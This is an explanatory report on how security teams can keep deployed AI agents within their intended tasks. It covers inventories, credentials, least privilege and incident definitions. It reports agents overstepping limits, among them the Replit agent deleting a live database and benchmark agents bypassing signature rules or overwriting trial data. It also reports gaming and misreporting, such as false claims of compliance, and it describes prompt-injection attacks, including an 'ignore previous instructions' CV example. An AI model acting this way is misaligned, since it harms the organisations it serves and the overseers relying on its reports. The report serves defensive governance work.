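# Governing AI agents as a security function: keeping deployed agents to what they are intended to do

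## Deployed agents and the work of a security team

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and credentials that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal with little or no human direction at each step. An agent can open an invoice, look up the supplier in the accounts system and send the payment, whereas a chatbot answers a question and leaves its user to act on the answer. Organisations now let agents act on their behalf in email, source code, customer records and payment systems. They therefore need agent governance, which means deciding what each agent may do, enforcing that decision, checking that the agent keeps to it and assigning responsibility for the results.

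A security team at a large firm can expect to find agents in use somewhere in the organisation, though probably not in most departments. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 1,719 people whom the consultancy McKinsey surveyed in May and June 2026. Of respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said that their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at about 22%. These are shares of respondents, not of firms. The shares for individual functions were much lower, and the highest, in IT, was 12% across organisations of every size.

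### The parts of an agent

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To let it act, engineers connect it to tools and the machine on which the work runs, using software called a harness. The harness gives the model the goal, any standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model outputs the name of a tool and the details to pass to it, such as a supplier number. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This repeats until the model's output marks the job as finished or the process reaches a limit.

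Tools are whatever the harness can run in this way, such as a web search, a command on a server or a request to the payment system. Many organisations connect them through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and other software. A single connection may allow both minor and powerful actions, so an agent that can search a company's support tickets may also be able to administer the whole ticket system.

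Credentials are the keys, passwords and tokens by which those systems recognise the agent and decide what to let it do. Any model can do a great deal of damage with an administrator's password, though a more capable model may find more uses for a credential. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, ties the level of risk directly to the privileges an agent holds. Each part added to an agent also gives an attacker another way in. The agencies count memory, outside data sources and planning workflows among these parts, and they note that some agents can create sub-agents and hand them pieces of the task.

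These parts can belong to different companies. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for chief information security officers (CISOs), who usually lead security teams, distinguishes two arrangements. In the first, the deploying organisation runs the harness on its own machines, holds the credentials and rents only the model. In the second, a provider runs the harness as well as the model, and takes on much of the work of securing it. The deploying organisation still decides who may start the agent, which data and applications it can reach, how much authority it has and when a person must approve a step. But it may not be able to see inside the provider's part of the system, and has to rely on whatever evidence the provider supplies. In both arrangements, the environment around the harness has to isolate the agent from the rest of the machine, because the harness does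 not do this automatically.

### Employees, conventional software and agents

Organisations have long experience of controlling people and programs. An agent resembles both in some respects, so the existing methods seem as though they should work for agents too.

OpenAI compares how an employee, a conventional program and an agent would pay an approved invoice. The employee checks the invoice against the purchase order and the supplier's record, notices anything odd and decides whether to pay or ask. The program applies fixed rules and stops when an invoice falls outside them. The agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses among its tools and adapts when something is missing. On a routine invoice, all three reach the same result. They act differently if the subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and invoices cannot go out without it. The employee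 recognises that renewal would be a new commitment and refers the decision to someone more senior. The program has no rule for this case and stops. The agent may infer that renewal serves the task and try to pay. Its permissions would allow the payment because the supplier and amount are within its limits, even though nobody asked it to agree to a new contract.

The comparison assumes a conscientious employee, though many real clerks have renewed contracts without the authority to do so. It still shows that an agent combines a clerk's discretion with a program's speed. An organisation controls its staff largely by training them, relying on them to ask when in doubt, and holding them to account afterwards. It controls a program largely by testing it, on the assumption that it will keep behaving as it did in the test. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give reasons to think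 that agents weaken both methods. An agent may act differently on identical prompts, because of randomness in the model and differences in the surrounding text, so a passed test is weaker evidence for an agent than for a program. Agents can also work faster than people can watch them, and governance mechanisms designed for people do not always work for agents.

### What a security team already does

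A security team protects an organisation's systems and data. Version 2.0 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Cybersecurity Framework (NIST, 2024) groups the outcomes of a security programme under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Governing means setting strategy, policy and roles. Identifying means knowing what the organisation owns and depends on, and what threatens it. The other four cover using safeguards, finding possible attacks, containing incidents and restoring what they damaged.

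Much of a security team's daily work is managing identity and access. When somebody joins the company, the team, often with the IT department, sets rules for what the new account can open. When that person changes roles or leaves, the team makes sure the old access is removed. It also writes policies, such as a ban on sending customer data to private email addresses, and installs software that blocks messages that break them. It monitors activity by collecting records from many systems and looking for unusual patterns, such as one account logging in from two continents within an hour. When responding to an incident, the team disables the account, isolates the affected machine, works out what the intruder touched and helps restore service. It also supports audits by keeping the evidence reviewers need to check who had access to what and whether the controls worked.

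NIST wrote the framework to cover all the information technology an organisation uses, including AI systems. The framework lists outcomes but leaves each organisation to decide who carries out which part, so it cannot by itself settle whether controlling agents is the security team's job.

### Some terms from security

Security practitioners traditionally sort what they protect under three properties. Confidentiality means that only those entitled to information can read it. Integrity means that information and systems stay accurate and that only those entitled to change them do so. Availability means that they work when people need them. An invoice agent could damage confidentiality by emailing the supplier list to a stranger, integrity by overwriting a supplier's bank details, or availability by sending the accounts system so many requests that it stops responding. The unwanted subscription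 doesn't fit neatly under any of the three.

Least privilege means giving each user or program only the access its role requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would limit that access to the exact resources, operations and period of time the work needs. Their example of a violation is a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person who asked.

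Under zero trust, a system checks identity and authority at every request, even when the request comes from inside the company's network or from someone who has already logged in. Repeated checks matter for agents because an agent may run for hours and change course many times. If the system checks permissions only when the agent starts, an attacker who gains control later can keep using an approval that should no longer hold.

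Engineers use "blast radius" to mean how much harm a failure can do. OpenAI uses it to mean the harm that remains possible with security controls in place.

Prompt injection is the only term in this list specific to language models. An attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the instructions redirect the agent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the system beyond submitting a CV can add hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the system may do so.

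David C's comparison with SQL injection explains why prompt injection is hard to fix. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and for years attackers could type commands into a web form and have the database run them. Programmers fixed this with the parameterised query, which keeps what the user typed separate from the command so that the database never executes it. This works because a database can handle data and instructions separately, whereas a language model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can train a model to prioritise its operator's instructions, or mark outside content as data, but these measures only make attacks less likely to succeed and don't create a firm boundary. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete cure. He hedges this judgement, which is about current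 models, but designers should still assume that an attacker can sometimes use any tool the agent can use, and should put limits outside the model that hold even when that happens.

### Three jobs that are easy to confuse

"AI agents and security" can refer to different kinds of work, but much of the discussion is about using agents to defend systems. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) gives examples, including Google's CodeMender, which finds and patches flaws in software, and a two-year competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which seven finalist teams built systems to do the same for open-source code. Cisco also surveyed 8,000 security leaders in May 2026 and asked them to choose up to three areas for investment over the next two years. AI-powered defence came first, with 36%. Cisco sells security products, and the organisations described their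 own projects, so the examples are better evidence of what defenders are trying than of how well it works.

Defending agents against attackers is a different job. It extends the security team's traditional work of keeping intruders out to a new point of entry, the agent, which can be attacked through prompt injection, stolen credentials and corrupted tools. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to a company's finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent relies on, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because the attacker acts under the agent's trusted identity.

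The claim below is about governing what an organisation's own agents do, which can be a problem even without an attacker. The same agencies imagine an agent whose goal is to keep a system running as much of the time as possible. It switches off security updates because they require a restart. Nobody has broken in or stolen a password, and the agent is pursuing its goal, but it has done something no competent administrator would want. The invoice agent that renews a subscription is a milder case of the same kind.

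The jobs overlap in practice. A spending limit on the payment system stops both a hijacked agent and an overeager one. An agent that a security team uses for defence is also one of the organisation's own agents, and in July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate listed live monitoring, alerts, logs of actions and a means of halting the agent among the possible safeguards for such agents. A single event can also fall under different jobs for different organisations. That same month Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion carried out by AI agents. According to Cisco, OpenAI then confirmed that one of its unreleased models was involved, during an internal evaluation. The event was an outside attack for the defenders at Hugging Face and a failure by OpenAI to keep its own agents within bounds.

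Official guidance does not always divide this work in the same way. In a preliminary draft that applies its framework to AI, NIST names three areas of work: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. The third concerns other people's AI. Governing an organisation's own agents is not a separate area. It would presumably fall under securing AI systems, where it could easily be reduced to checking whether an attacker can get in.

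### The claim

The claim is that, as organisations hand more of their work to agents, keeping those agents to what the organisation intends becomes a central part of a security team's job, alongside keeping intruders out. OpenAI comes close to asserting this when it tells security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts and to ensure that its tasks stay within permitted bounds. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners take a narrower position, that organisations should handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks and not as a separate discipline. This leaves open who should decide what an agent is for. In a modest reading of the claim, the security team builds and runs the controls while others in the organisation decide what the agents should do. In a more ambitious reading, the security team also makes those decisions and answers for the results.

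## What it means for an agent to do what it was intended to do

To keep an agent to what the organisation intends, someone must first decide what counts as the intention. It could be any of four things, which often conflict: the result wanted by the principal (the person or organisation for whom the agent acts); the instruction, which expresses some of what the principal wanted; the organisation's policy on who may do what; or the permissions engineers set in the technical controls, which determine which actions the agent can take. People call an action "authorised" on the basis of any one of these, so two colleagues can disagree about whether an agent was authorised to make a particular payment.

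### The invoice agent, measured four ways

Suppose a finance manager tells OpenAI's invoice agent to process the week's approved invoices. She wants each supplier to be paid the right amount, once, with no surprises for the company. Company policy requires a manager's signature on any new contract and a second signature on any payment above $10,000. The payment system also blocks the agent from making payments above that amount. The table compares the subscription renewal with three other things the agent might do.

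| What the agent does | Did the manager want it? | Does the instruction cover it? | Does policy allow it? | Do the permissions allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays an approved invoice for $2,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Renews the document-signing subscription | Perhaps | No | Not without a manager's signature | Yes |
| Pays an approved invoice again when the supplier resends it | No | On a literal reading | No | Yes |
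| Pays an approved invoice for $15,000 | Yes | Yes | With a second signature | No |

The renewal passes the permissions test, the only test a machine applies automatically. OpenAI still considers the renewal outside the agent's task because signing a contract has legal consequences for the company.

Permissions are a poor guide to what an agent is intended to do because engineers usually grant them before anyone knows which tasks will come up. They cover what the agent may need at some point, which is more than any single task requires. OpenAI warns security teams that an agent's credential does not give it authority for a task, and that connecting an agent to a tool does not authorize the agent to do everything the tool can do.

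The manager's wishes would be the best guide to what the agent was intended to do, but no one can inspect them, and she may never have thought about the subscription. She may be pleased to hear that the agent renewed it, but her approval afterwards doesn't mean the agent was authorized to do so. If a company treats later approval as authorization, its agents will make more renewals, including some it doesn't want.

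That leaves the instruction and the policy as standards that someone other than the manager can check. The task scope is what the instruction covers, and an action is unintended if it falls outside that scope or violates policy, whatever caused it. The renewal is therefore unintended even if the manager welcomes it. If she clearly asked for a foolish payment and policy allows it, the mistake is hers, not the agent's.

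Task scope is hard to write down, though, because no instruction lists every step needed to carry it out. Nobody told the agent to open the purchase order or look up the supplier, yet it cannot process an invoice without doing both. The renewal also helps with the task, but unlike looking up a supplier, it binds the company to a contract. So the organisation has to ask both whether a step helps finish the job and whether it commits the organisation to something, or moves money or data, beyond what the principal requested. OpenAI's remedy applies this distinction by letting routine invoices go ahead and sending new commitments to someone independent of the agent for a decision.

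### An answer from accounting

Security researchers faced this problem long before language models. In 1987, David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, published a paper comparing military and commercial security policies. Military systems were mainly meant to stop people reading secrets, but Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worried more about integrity. Keeping outsiders away was not enough to protect it, they said, because an authorised clerk could also corrupt the books by fraud or mistake. They asked how a system could ensure that authorised users made only proper changes.

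Clark and Wilson's model has two main parts. The first is that users change important data only through well-formed transactions, which are procedures that someone has certified as taking the data from one valid state to another. The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data. The second part is separation of duty. In their purchasing example, different people authorise the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the arrival of the invoice and authorise the payment, so none of them alone can make the company pay for goods that never came.

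Under this model, the invoice agent would have no general power to send money. It could only run a procedure that pays invoices matching both an order and a delivery. The procedure would reject the renewal because there is no order for it, and nobody would need to work out what the agent was trying to do.

This safety depends on somebody foreseeing and certifying every procedure, but companies buy agents partly because agents can put together steps that nobody laid out for them. A series of proper steps can also have an improper result. OpenAI includes this among the failures that security teams should test for, and gives the example of an agent that can both read sensitive data and send messages outside the company. Each ability may be harmless by itself, but together they can let the data leak. Clark and Wilson also left it to the people who certify procedures to decide which ones are proper.

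### Why agents leave their scope

An unintended action can begin in at least five ways. The agent may misread its instruction, for example by deleting a backlog of invoices when told to clear it. It may read the instruction correctly but go beyond its limits in pursuing the goal. An attacker may redirect it by prompt injection, perhaps with hidden text in an invoice that gives a new bank account. A thief may steal its credentials and make payments in its name, so that the payment log shows the agent's identity even though the model did nothing. Or someone may have configured the agent badly, for instance by connecting it to the live accounts instead of a test copy.

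Prompt injection resembles an older problem that the programmer Norm Hardy called the "confused deputy". His 1988 essay describes a compiler on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the customers' billing file was in the same directory. A user who had no permission to change the billing file asked the compiler to save debugging output and gave that file's name as the destination. The compiler did have permission, so it overwrote the bills. It was acting partly on the user's authority and partly on its own, and it had no way to specify which it was using when it opened a file.

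An agent that reads a supplier's invoice is in a similar position, because it acts on the supplier's text with the company's power to pay. Hardy's remedy was to require anyone who names a file to also hand over the right to use it. A user with no right to the billing file would have had nothing to hand over. For the invoice agent, this could mean a payment credential that works only for the bank account on the approved order. Hidden text in the invoice could still mislead the model, but it could not send the money to a different account.

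The subscription renewal is a different problem because nobody tricked the agent, and it used only the company's own authority. A narrow credential would still have stopped the renewal, but by limiting what the agent could do on its own judgement rather than by protecting against someone else's request.

Knowing the cause matters because different causes need different fixes; a clearer instruction does nothing about a stolen password. But many cases do not fit neatly under one cause. In an example from OpenAI, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the code repository contains an instruction to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. If an attacker planted the instruction, this is prompt injection. But a colleague could have written the same line in good faith a year earlier, for another purpose, and the agent might do the same thing. The two cases differ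 only in the writer's motive, which the agent and the people investigating it may be unable to discover.

Suppose an agent lacks access to a server, finds an administrator's password in an old file and uses it. Someone configured the system badly by leaving the password there. The agent went past its limits in pursuit of its goal by using it. The server's log shows a valid login by the wrong party, as it would if someone had stolen the password. All three descriptions are correct, so it makes more sense to treat each cause as a contributing factor and ask whether removing it would have prevented the harm.

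In-Q-Tel (2026), a firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, avoids some of this with a coarser scheme. It divides AI failures into intentional ones, such as backdoors and poisoned training data, and unintentional ones, such as unauthorised decisions and user error. Investigators only have to decide whether anyone meant harm. But the scheme puts the renewal and the badly configured agent in the same group, although the first calls for limiting the agent's authority and the second for correcting a setting.

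### Control incidents

US agencies now officially distinguish an agent that an attacker misleads from one that strays by itself, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The publication sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but say the practices may also apply to those that deploy them.

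The document uses "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones would have used "artificial intelligence". The term does not refer to how intelligent the systems are. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt it. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, it covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI unless the law changes.

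In an "SI control incident", one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that compromise policies, controls or security measures the operator imposed to define the task scope or ensure human oversight. The policies may be explicit or implicit, and the incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that fell short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

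The invoice agent's renewal could meet the definition, which covers implicit policies and applies whether or not the permissions allowed the action. The agencies also list unauthorised financial transactions among their examples. A small subscription probably isn't "significant", though, and the agencies leave a system for scoring severity to future work.

They also distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, which US law already defines and in which a system or its information is the target. This is a change of emphasis from *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a presentation on NIST's incident guidance five months earlier. That presentation listed several roles that AI can play, of which only victim or target met the working definition.

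One event can be both kinds of incident, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being instructed to. The distinction between source and target also doesn't separate the two kinds cleanly, because the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident includes violations of security policies and acceptable use policies. An agent that makes a forbidden payment might well violate one of these policies.

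#### Why the definition leaves out prompt injection

The agencies call an action "uninstructed" when neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. Hidden text from an attacker counts as an instruction, though an illegitimate one, so they do not treat an action that follows from it as the primary cause of a control incident. They treat a model with a deliberately planted backdoor the same way. A legal commentary in the National Law Review reduces the test to whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

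It makes sense to separate prompt injections from uninstructed actions because they require different responses. After a prompt injection, responders need to look for the attacker and close the route the attacker used. An uninstructed action involves no attacker, and the agent may repeat it. NIST may organise its general guidance along similar lines. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the institute is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

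Some incidents would still fall on both sides of the boundary. Suppose hidden text tells the invoice agent to send out the supplier list, and the agent does so but also switches off its own logging, which the text never mentioned. The agencies exclude only actions that result from the injection, so switching off the logging could count as a control incident on its own.

A more practical objection is that responders cannot know the cause when an incident begins. They see a payment to an unfamiliar account, and the payment log looks the same whether the agent followed hidden text, misread an invoice or had its credentials stolen. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 gave this objection some support. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, they warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss both prompt injection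 and unauthorised actions by agents. They added that investigators may struggle to reproduce an incident because agents behave differently from run to run. Japan's AI Safety Institute argues that existing response frameworks do not deal adequately with decisions whose reasons nobody can observe, and that an organisation that cannot tell how far the damage extends may shut down far more than it needs to.

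The objection is right that the two kinds of incident can be hard to tell apart in the first hours. The definition is still useful because prompt injection leaves evidence that a spontaneous action does not. The hidden text was part of the model's input, so an organisation that kept the input can search it later. Finding nothing is weaker evidence that the agent acted spontaneously, since the record may be incomplete and a provider may hold part of it. A deploying organisation would do better to open every such case as an unintended action of unknown cause, and to classify it as a "control incident" only if an investigation supports that finding. Sending the two kinds of incident to different teams from the start will sometimes send them to the wrong one.

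### Agents that break rules without an attacker

This matters mainly because agents can leave their scope without an attacker pushing them. In an early, well-known case from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the SaaStr community for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, which hosts software development online. He had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent to alter nothing without his permission. The agent then erased the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It also told him, incorrectly, that he could not restore the data.

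Lemkin did not want the deletion and his instructions forbade it, but the agent's permissions allowed it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged what had happened and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. That points to configuration as a contributing cause, because the separation would have made the agent's commands run on a test copy. The agent's explanation that it had panicked is poor evidence, because a model asked why it did something produces a plausible answer that may not match the actual cause. Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts at the time, and a single case cannot show how often such things happen.

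#### Rules in documents and rules from the user

Researchers can measure the behaviour more systematically in simulated workplaces. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) has 97 scenarios set in seven fictional organisations, including a payments company and a health system. In each, a well-meaning user hands over an ordinary task and leaves. The agent cannot complete the task without breaking a rule, such as a required signature or a legal hold on some records. Everyone who could approve an exception is away, so the agent can either break the rule or stop and report. To determine whether the agent broke the rule, software rather than another model checks whether the protected item changed.

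Two features of the design bear on the difference between instruction and policy. First, each scenario has one version in which the rule appears only in an internal document that the task points to, and another in which the user states the same rule in the instruction. Second, the researchers ran each version with and without "persistence", in which the harness tells the agent to keep working until the task is complete. If the agent stops, the harness sends it back to work up to six times, with a notice that the reminder does not come from the user.

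The tests covered 12 open models, whose developers publish them for others to run. Without persistence, the models broke the user's rule in 4.7% of runs on average and the document's rule in 32.2%. With persistence, the averages rose to 8.5% and 43.6%. Rates varied widely between models. With persistence and the rule in a document, GLM 5.3 broke the rule in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%.

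Simple misreading explains few of these violations. In 98.3% of the cases where a persistent agent broke a document's rule, the rule had appeared on its screen before it first used a work tool. In a sample of 98 such violations, another model acting as judge found 87 in which the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it. Agents most often cited the user's goal as their reason for overriding the rule. This is good evidence that pursuing a goal past its limits causes unintended actions, separately from misunderstanding.

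One run closely resembles the invoice agent's situation. The model, Gemma 4 12B, had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures but had only one. It tried to sign in the name of an authorised person, but the tool rejected the signature, so it stopped and reported that one was missing. After the harness sent it back to work a second time, it noted that the procedure reserved a certain payment route for money returned by a bank, then used that route anyway. When the user stated the signature rule in the instruction, the same model did not bypass the rule, even after six reminders.

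An organisation can apply this result with little effort by repeating its most important rules in each instruction. But a rule that persistent agents still break in 8.5% of runs is weak protection for a payment system, and a busy user will not always remember to state it. The organisation also cannot rely on the agent to admit when it has broken a rule. In a sample of violations by each model, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance in 12 of 20 cases, and Qwen 3.8 27B did so in none of 10.

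These rates come from scenarios in which following the rule always means falling short of the goal, so they do not predict how often an agent will break rules in ordinary work. Lee and colleagues also used only one harness and tested no proprietary models, which many companies rent.

#### Pressure to meet a target

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) includes proprietary models and varies the pressure on agents in a different way. Its results now cover models from 2026. Each of its 40 scenarios ties success to a performance target. The agent's standing instructions include ethical, legal or safety rules, but its tools make cheating possible. In one scenario, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. One model claimed without evidence that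 the other 25 patients' test results were data entry errors and overwrote them with values that qualified.

Across 12 models, the share of runs with intentional violations ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, with GPT-5.5 at 21.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 43.8%. Most models reached at least 25%. Claude Opus 4.7's result comes from 80 runs on 40 scenarios, and the researchers' statistical bound is consistent with a true failure rate of almost 9% of scenarios.

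Each scenario came in two versions. One told the model outright to meet a target, and the other only made clear how much depended on meeting it. In 50 pairs, a model broke the rules only when told to meet the target, and in 30 it did so only under the softer wording. So a manager cannot prevent violations just by avoiding orders to meet the target at any cost. The setting also mattered. Models cheated in 66.7% of runs when preparing a statistical analysis for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when doing much the same work for a grant renewal.

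A panel of four models scored these runs, and no human checked their verdicts. At least three of the four agreed on whether a run crossed the line in 96.5% of cases, so the scoring was consistent, but it may not have been correct. The researchers describe the benchmark as a stress test and say it should not be used to estimate failure rates in deployment. It is better suited to comparing models on the same tasks. Among nine families of models, the rate of crossing the line fell from the older version to the newer one in five and rose in four. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 6.3% with GPT-5.1 to 21.2% with GPT-5.5, which is too large an increase to attribute to chance. An organisation that had tested its agent on the older model would therefore have to test it again after upgrading.

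## Inventory, identity and delegated authority

An organisation can retest an agent after a model upgrade only if it knows the agent exists. When something goes wrong, it also needs to know who is responsible for the agent and who the agent was working for. OpenAI's checklist for CISOs therefore starts with an inventory of agents, covering pilots as well as live deployments. Each entry records the agent's accountable owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take.

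### Finding the agents

A security team usually learns of a new account when someone requests it, such as a manager who has hired a clerk or an engineer setting up a long-running service. People often create agents without making a request. Oswal and Cadeddu argue in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) that anyone who can call a model's API can create an agent, which may exist only for a single task. They work for Aurite AI, which builds software for governing agents, so they have a commercial interest in the problem, but a developer with an API key can indeed build an agent in an afternoon without telling anyone.

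Security teams can look for agents in four main places, each of which leaves gaps.

| Where to look | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Connections from company machines to model providers | Which agent made a connection, and for whom; agents on a provider's servers |
| Access grants | Outside tools that employees have connected to company accounts | Agents that use a copied key or password |
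| Endpoint scans | Agent software on company laptops and servers | Agents on private devices or in a provider's cloud |
| Registries | Registered agents, with their owners and purposes | Agents that nobody registered |

Most access grants use OAuth, a family of standards that lets a person give one application access to an account on another without sharing the password. For example, once an employee clicks "allow", an AI note-taker can read the company calendar. Okta, which sells identity software, points out that each grant gives a program rights over company data, often with no verified owner. Okta sells an alternative to network and endpoint tools, but its technical argument against them is sound. They are bad at recognising agents because an agent's requests look like ordinary traffic and its process runs under a legitimate user's session.

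The lists from these sources will differ, and Oswal and Cadeddu consider the differences the most useful result. Code for an agent that nobody deployed is harmless, whereas a running program with a valid credential and no known code needs urgent attention. They have written software for this kind of scanning but haven't yet added it to their running system, so they can't say how well it works in practice.

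Their running system shows what known agents are trying to do, but it cannot detect an agent that never contacts it. It refuses any action that nobody has defined and records the attempt, so an administrator can decide whether to define that action. It keeps one row for each type of action so that repeated attempts don't fill the table. It stores the names of the action's parameters but not their values, because nobody has yet decided whether those values are safe to keep.

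Even with all these methods, the inventory will be incomplete. A sub-agent can start and finish between two scans, and an employee can run an agent on a home computer. Organisations can limit the damage by making important systems reject unregistered agents. If the payment system requires agents to use credentials issued only to registered agents, an unregistered agent can't pay anyone unless it uses a person's login.

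### Survey figures

Published figures on how well organisations know their agents are weak. Okta, a vendor, reports from its 2025 survey that 91% of organisations use agents but only 10% of leaders have a well-developed strategy for managing non-human identities. Okta's article gives no sample size. Non-human identities also include ordinary service accounts, so the 10% does not measure how many organisations have an inventory of agents. The 91% is much higher than McKinsey's figure for large firms, probably in part because it counts any use of agents, not just scaling them.

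Samantha Rule, CISO of the asset manager Ninety One, told a conference in Cape Town that the average enterprise has about 37 agents and that 24% of enterprises have full visibility of the traffic between agents (ITWeb, 2026). ITWeb names no survey, sample or sponsor for these figures. The average is also reliable only if enterprises can count their agents, which is in doubt. Neither source gives the share of agents with a named owner.

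### The Vercel breach

A single access grant can be enough to let an attacker in. Vercel, a provider of software tools and cloud hosting for web developers, disclosed on 19 April 2026 that an intruder had entered its internal systems. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker first compromised Context.ai, an outside company's AI tool that one of Vercel's employees was using. SiliconANGLE's *Developer tooling provider Vercel discloses breach that exposed some users' data* (2026) describes the tool as a cloud platform that automates business tasks. The attacker used the compromised tool to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, and then the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker reached an internal environment and decrypted some customers' environment variables, settings that often include passwords and keys.

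Vercel calls these variables "non-sensitive" only because nobody had marked them as sensitive. It told customers to treat any keys, tokens or database credentials among them as potentially exposed. It first identified a limited group of affected customers, then a small number of additional accounts, and closed the incident on 16 October.

Vercel traced the incident to the tool's Google Workspace OAuth application. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News in *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026), Context.ai said that the attacker appears to have used a compromised OAuth token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, and that Vercel was not a Context.ai customer. The connection therefore probably came from an employee's own use of the tool rather than from a contract that Vercel's security team could have reviewed.

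In Vercel's account, the attacker exploited access that an employee had given to an AI tool, and no agent strayed from its task. Vercel published the tool's identifier and urged other organisations to check for it, because the wider compromise may have affected hundreds of users. An organisation with a list of its access grants could check in minutes. The list wouldn't have prevented the theft, but a narrower or shorter-lived grant might have limited what the attacker could do.

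### Agent owners

Each agent in the inventory needs an agent owner to decide whether it should keep its access. The owner is the named person responsible for the agent's purpose, access, exceptions and retirement, and need not be the principal. Forty people might use the invoice agent over a year, each as the principal for the tasks they request, while the head of accounts payable owns it throughout.

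Nik Kale, a security engineer writing for the professional body ISC2, recommends that each agent have a primary owner, a backup owner and a recurring review of its access. The primary owner, whom he calls a "sponsor", approves changes to the agent's privileges, handles exceptions and checks whether anyone still needs the agent. If the sponsor leaves the role, Kale says, the agent should not keep the authority it inherited. In some of the design reviews he attended, teams could explain what an agent was for but struggled to explain one of its credentials or tool permissions. This is one practitioner's experience, but it shows why listing an owner in a spreadsheet isn't enough if that person doesn't understand the agent's access well enough to review it.

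Stopping an agent when its owner leaves could also interrupt important work. If the invoice agent stops on the day its owner resigns, suppliers may go unpaid. A backup owner makes the strict rule workable because they can take over the agent or retire it properly.

### Identity, credential and authority

Security staff need to distinguish between an agent's identity, its credential and its authority. Its identity is which agent it is, its credential is how it proves that identity, and its authority is what it may do for the task at hand. As the subscription renewal showed, a valid credential does not give an agent authority.

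Identity is harder to define for an agent than for an employee. A company may run ten copies of its invoice agent at once, change the model behind them in March and add a tool in April. OpenAI suggests identifying an agent by combining a list of the software that makes it up, the identity of the running program, the task, and often the client and session. An investigator could then tell which copy made Tuesday's payments and what software it was running. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) leaves open whether an agent's identity should be fixed or should change with each task. A fixed identity is easier to assign to an owner, while an identity for each task makes it easier to stop one task without stopping the others. OpenAI's combination allows for both kinds of identity.

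An API key is a long string that a program presents to a service. The service accepts it from whoever holds it, so the key doesn't prove who is using it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that people often leave API keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that a key usually gives access to everything the service offers. The post recommends using short-lived tokens that work only for a particular service, and tying a token to a secret that its rightful holder keeps, so that a thief can't use the token without it.

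The platform running an agent can also issue credentials without anyone handing out a key. In Oswal and Cadeddu's design, the platform checks what the program is and where it runs, then gives it a credential that expires within minutes. The agent proves its identity through the connection. If its identity were instead taken from a name it wrote in its request, the agent could claim any identity.

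### What an organisation loses with borrowed accounts

The quickest way to get an agent working is to let it use someone's login. If the invoice agent runs in the finance manager's session, the accounts system records every payment as hers. Oswal and Cadeddu note that nobody can then tell her actions from the agent's in the logs. She could deny a payment she made, or be held responsible for one she never saw. The agent also gets all her access, including her power to sign contracts, although its task covers only invoices.

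If three agents share a service account, which is an account that belongs to a program rather than a person, the log shows the account but not which agent acted. The account must have every permission that any of the three needs, so each agent has more access than its work requires. To disable one agent's access, the security team may have to disable the account for all three.

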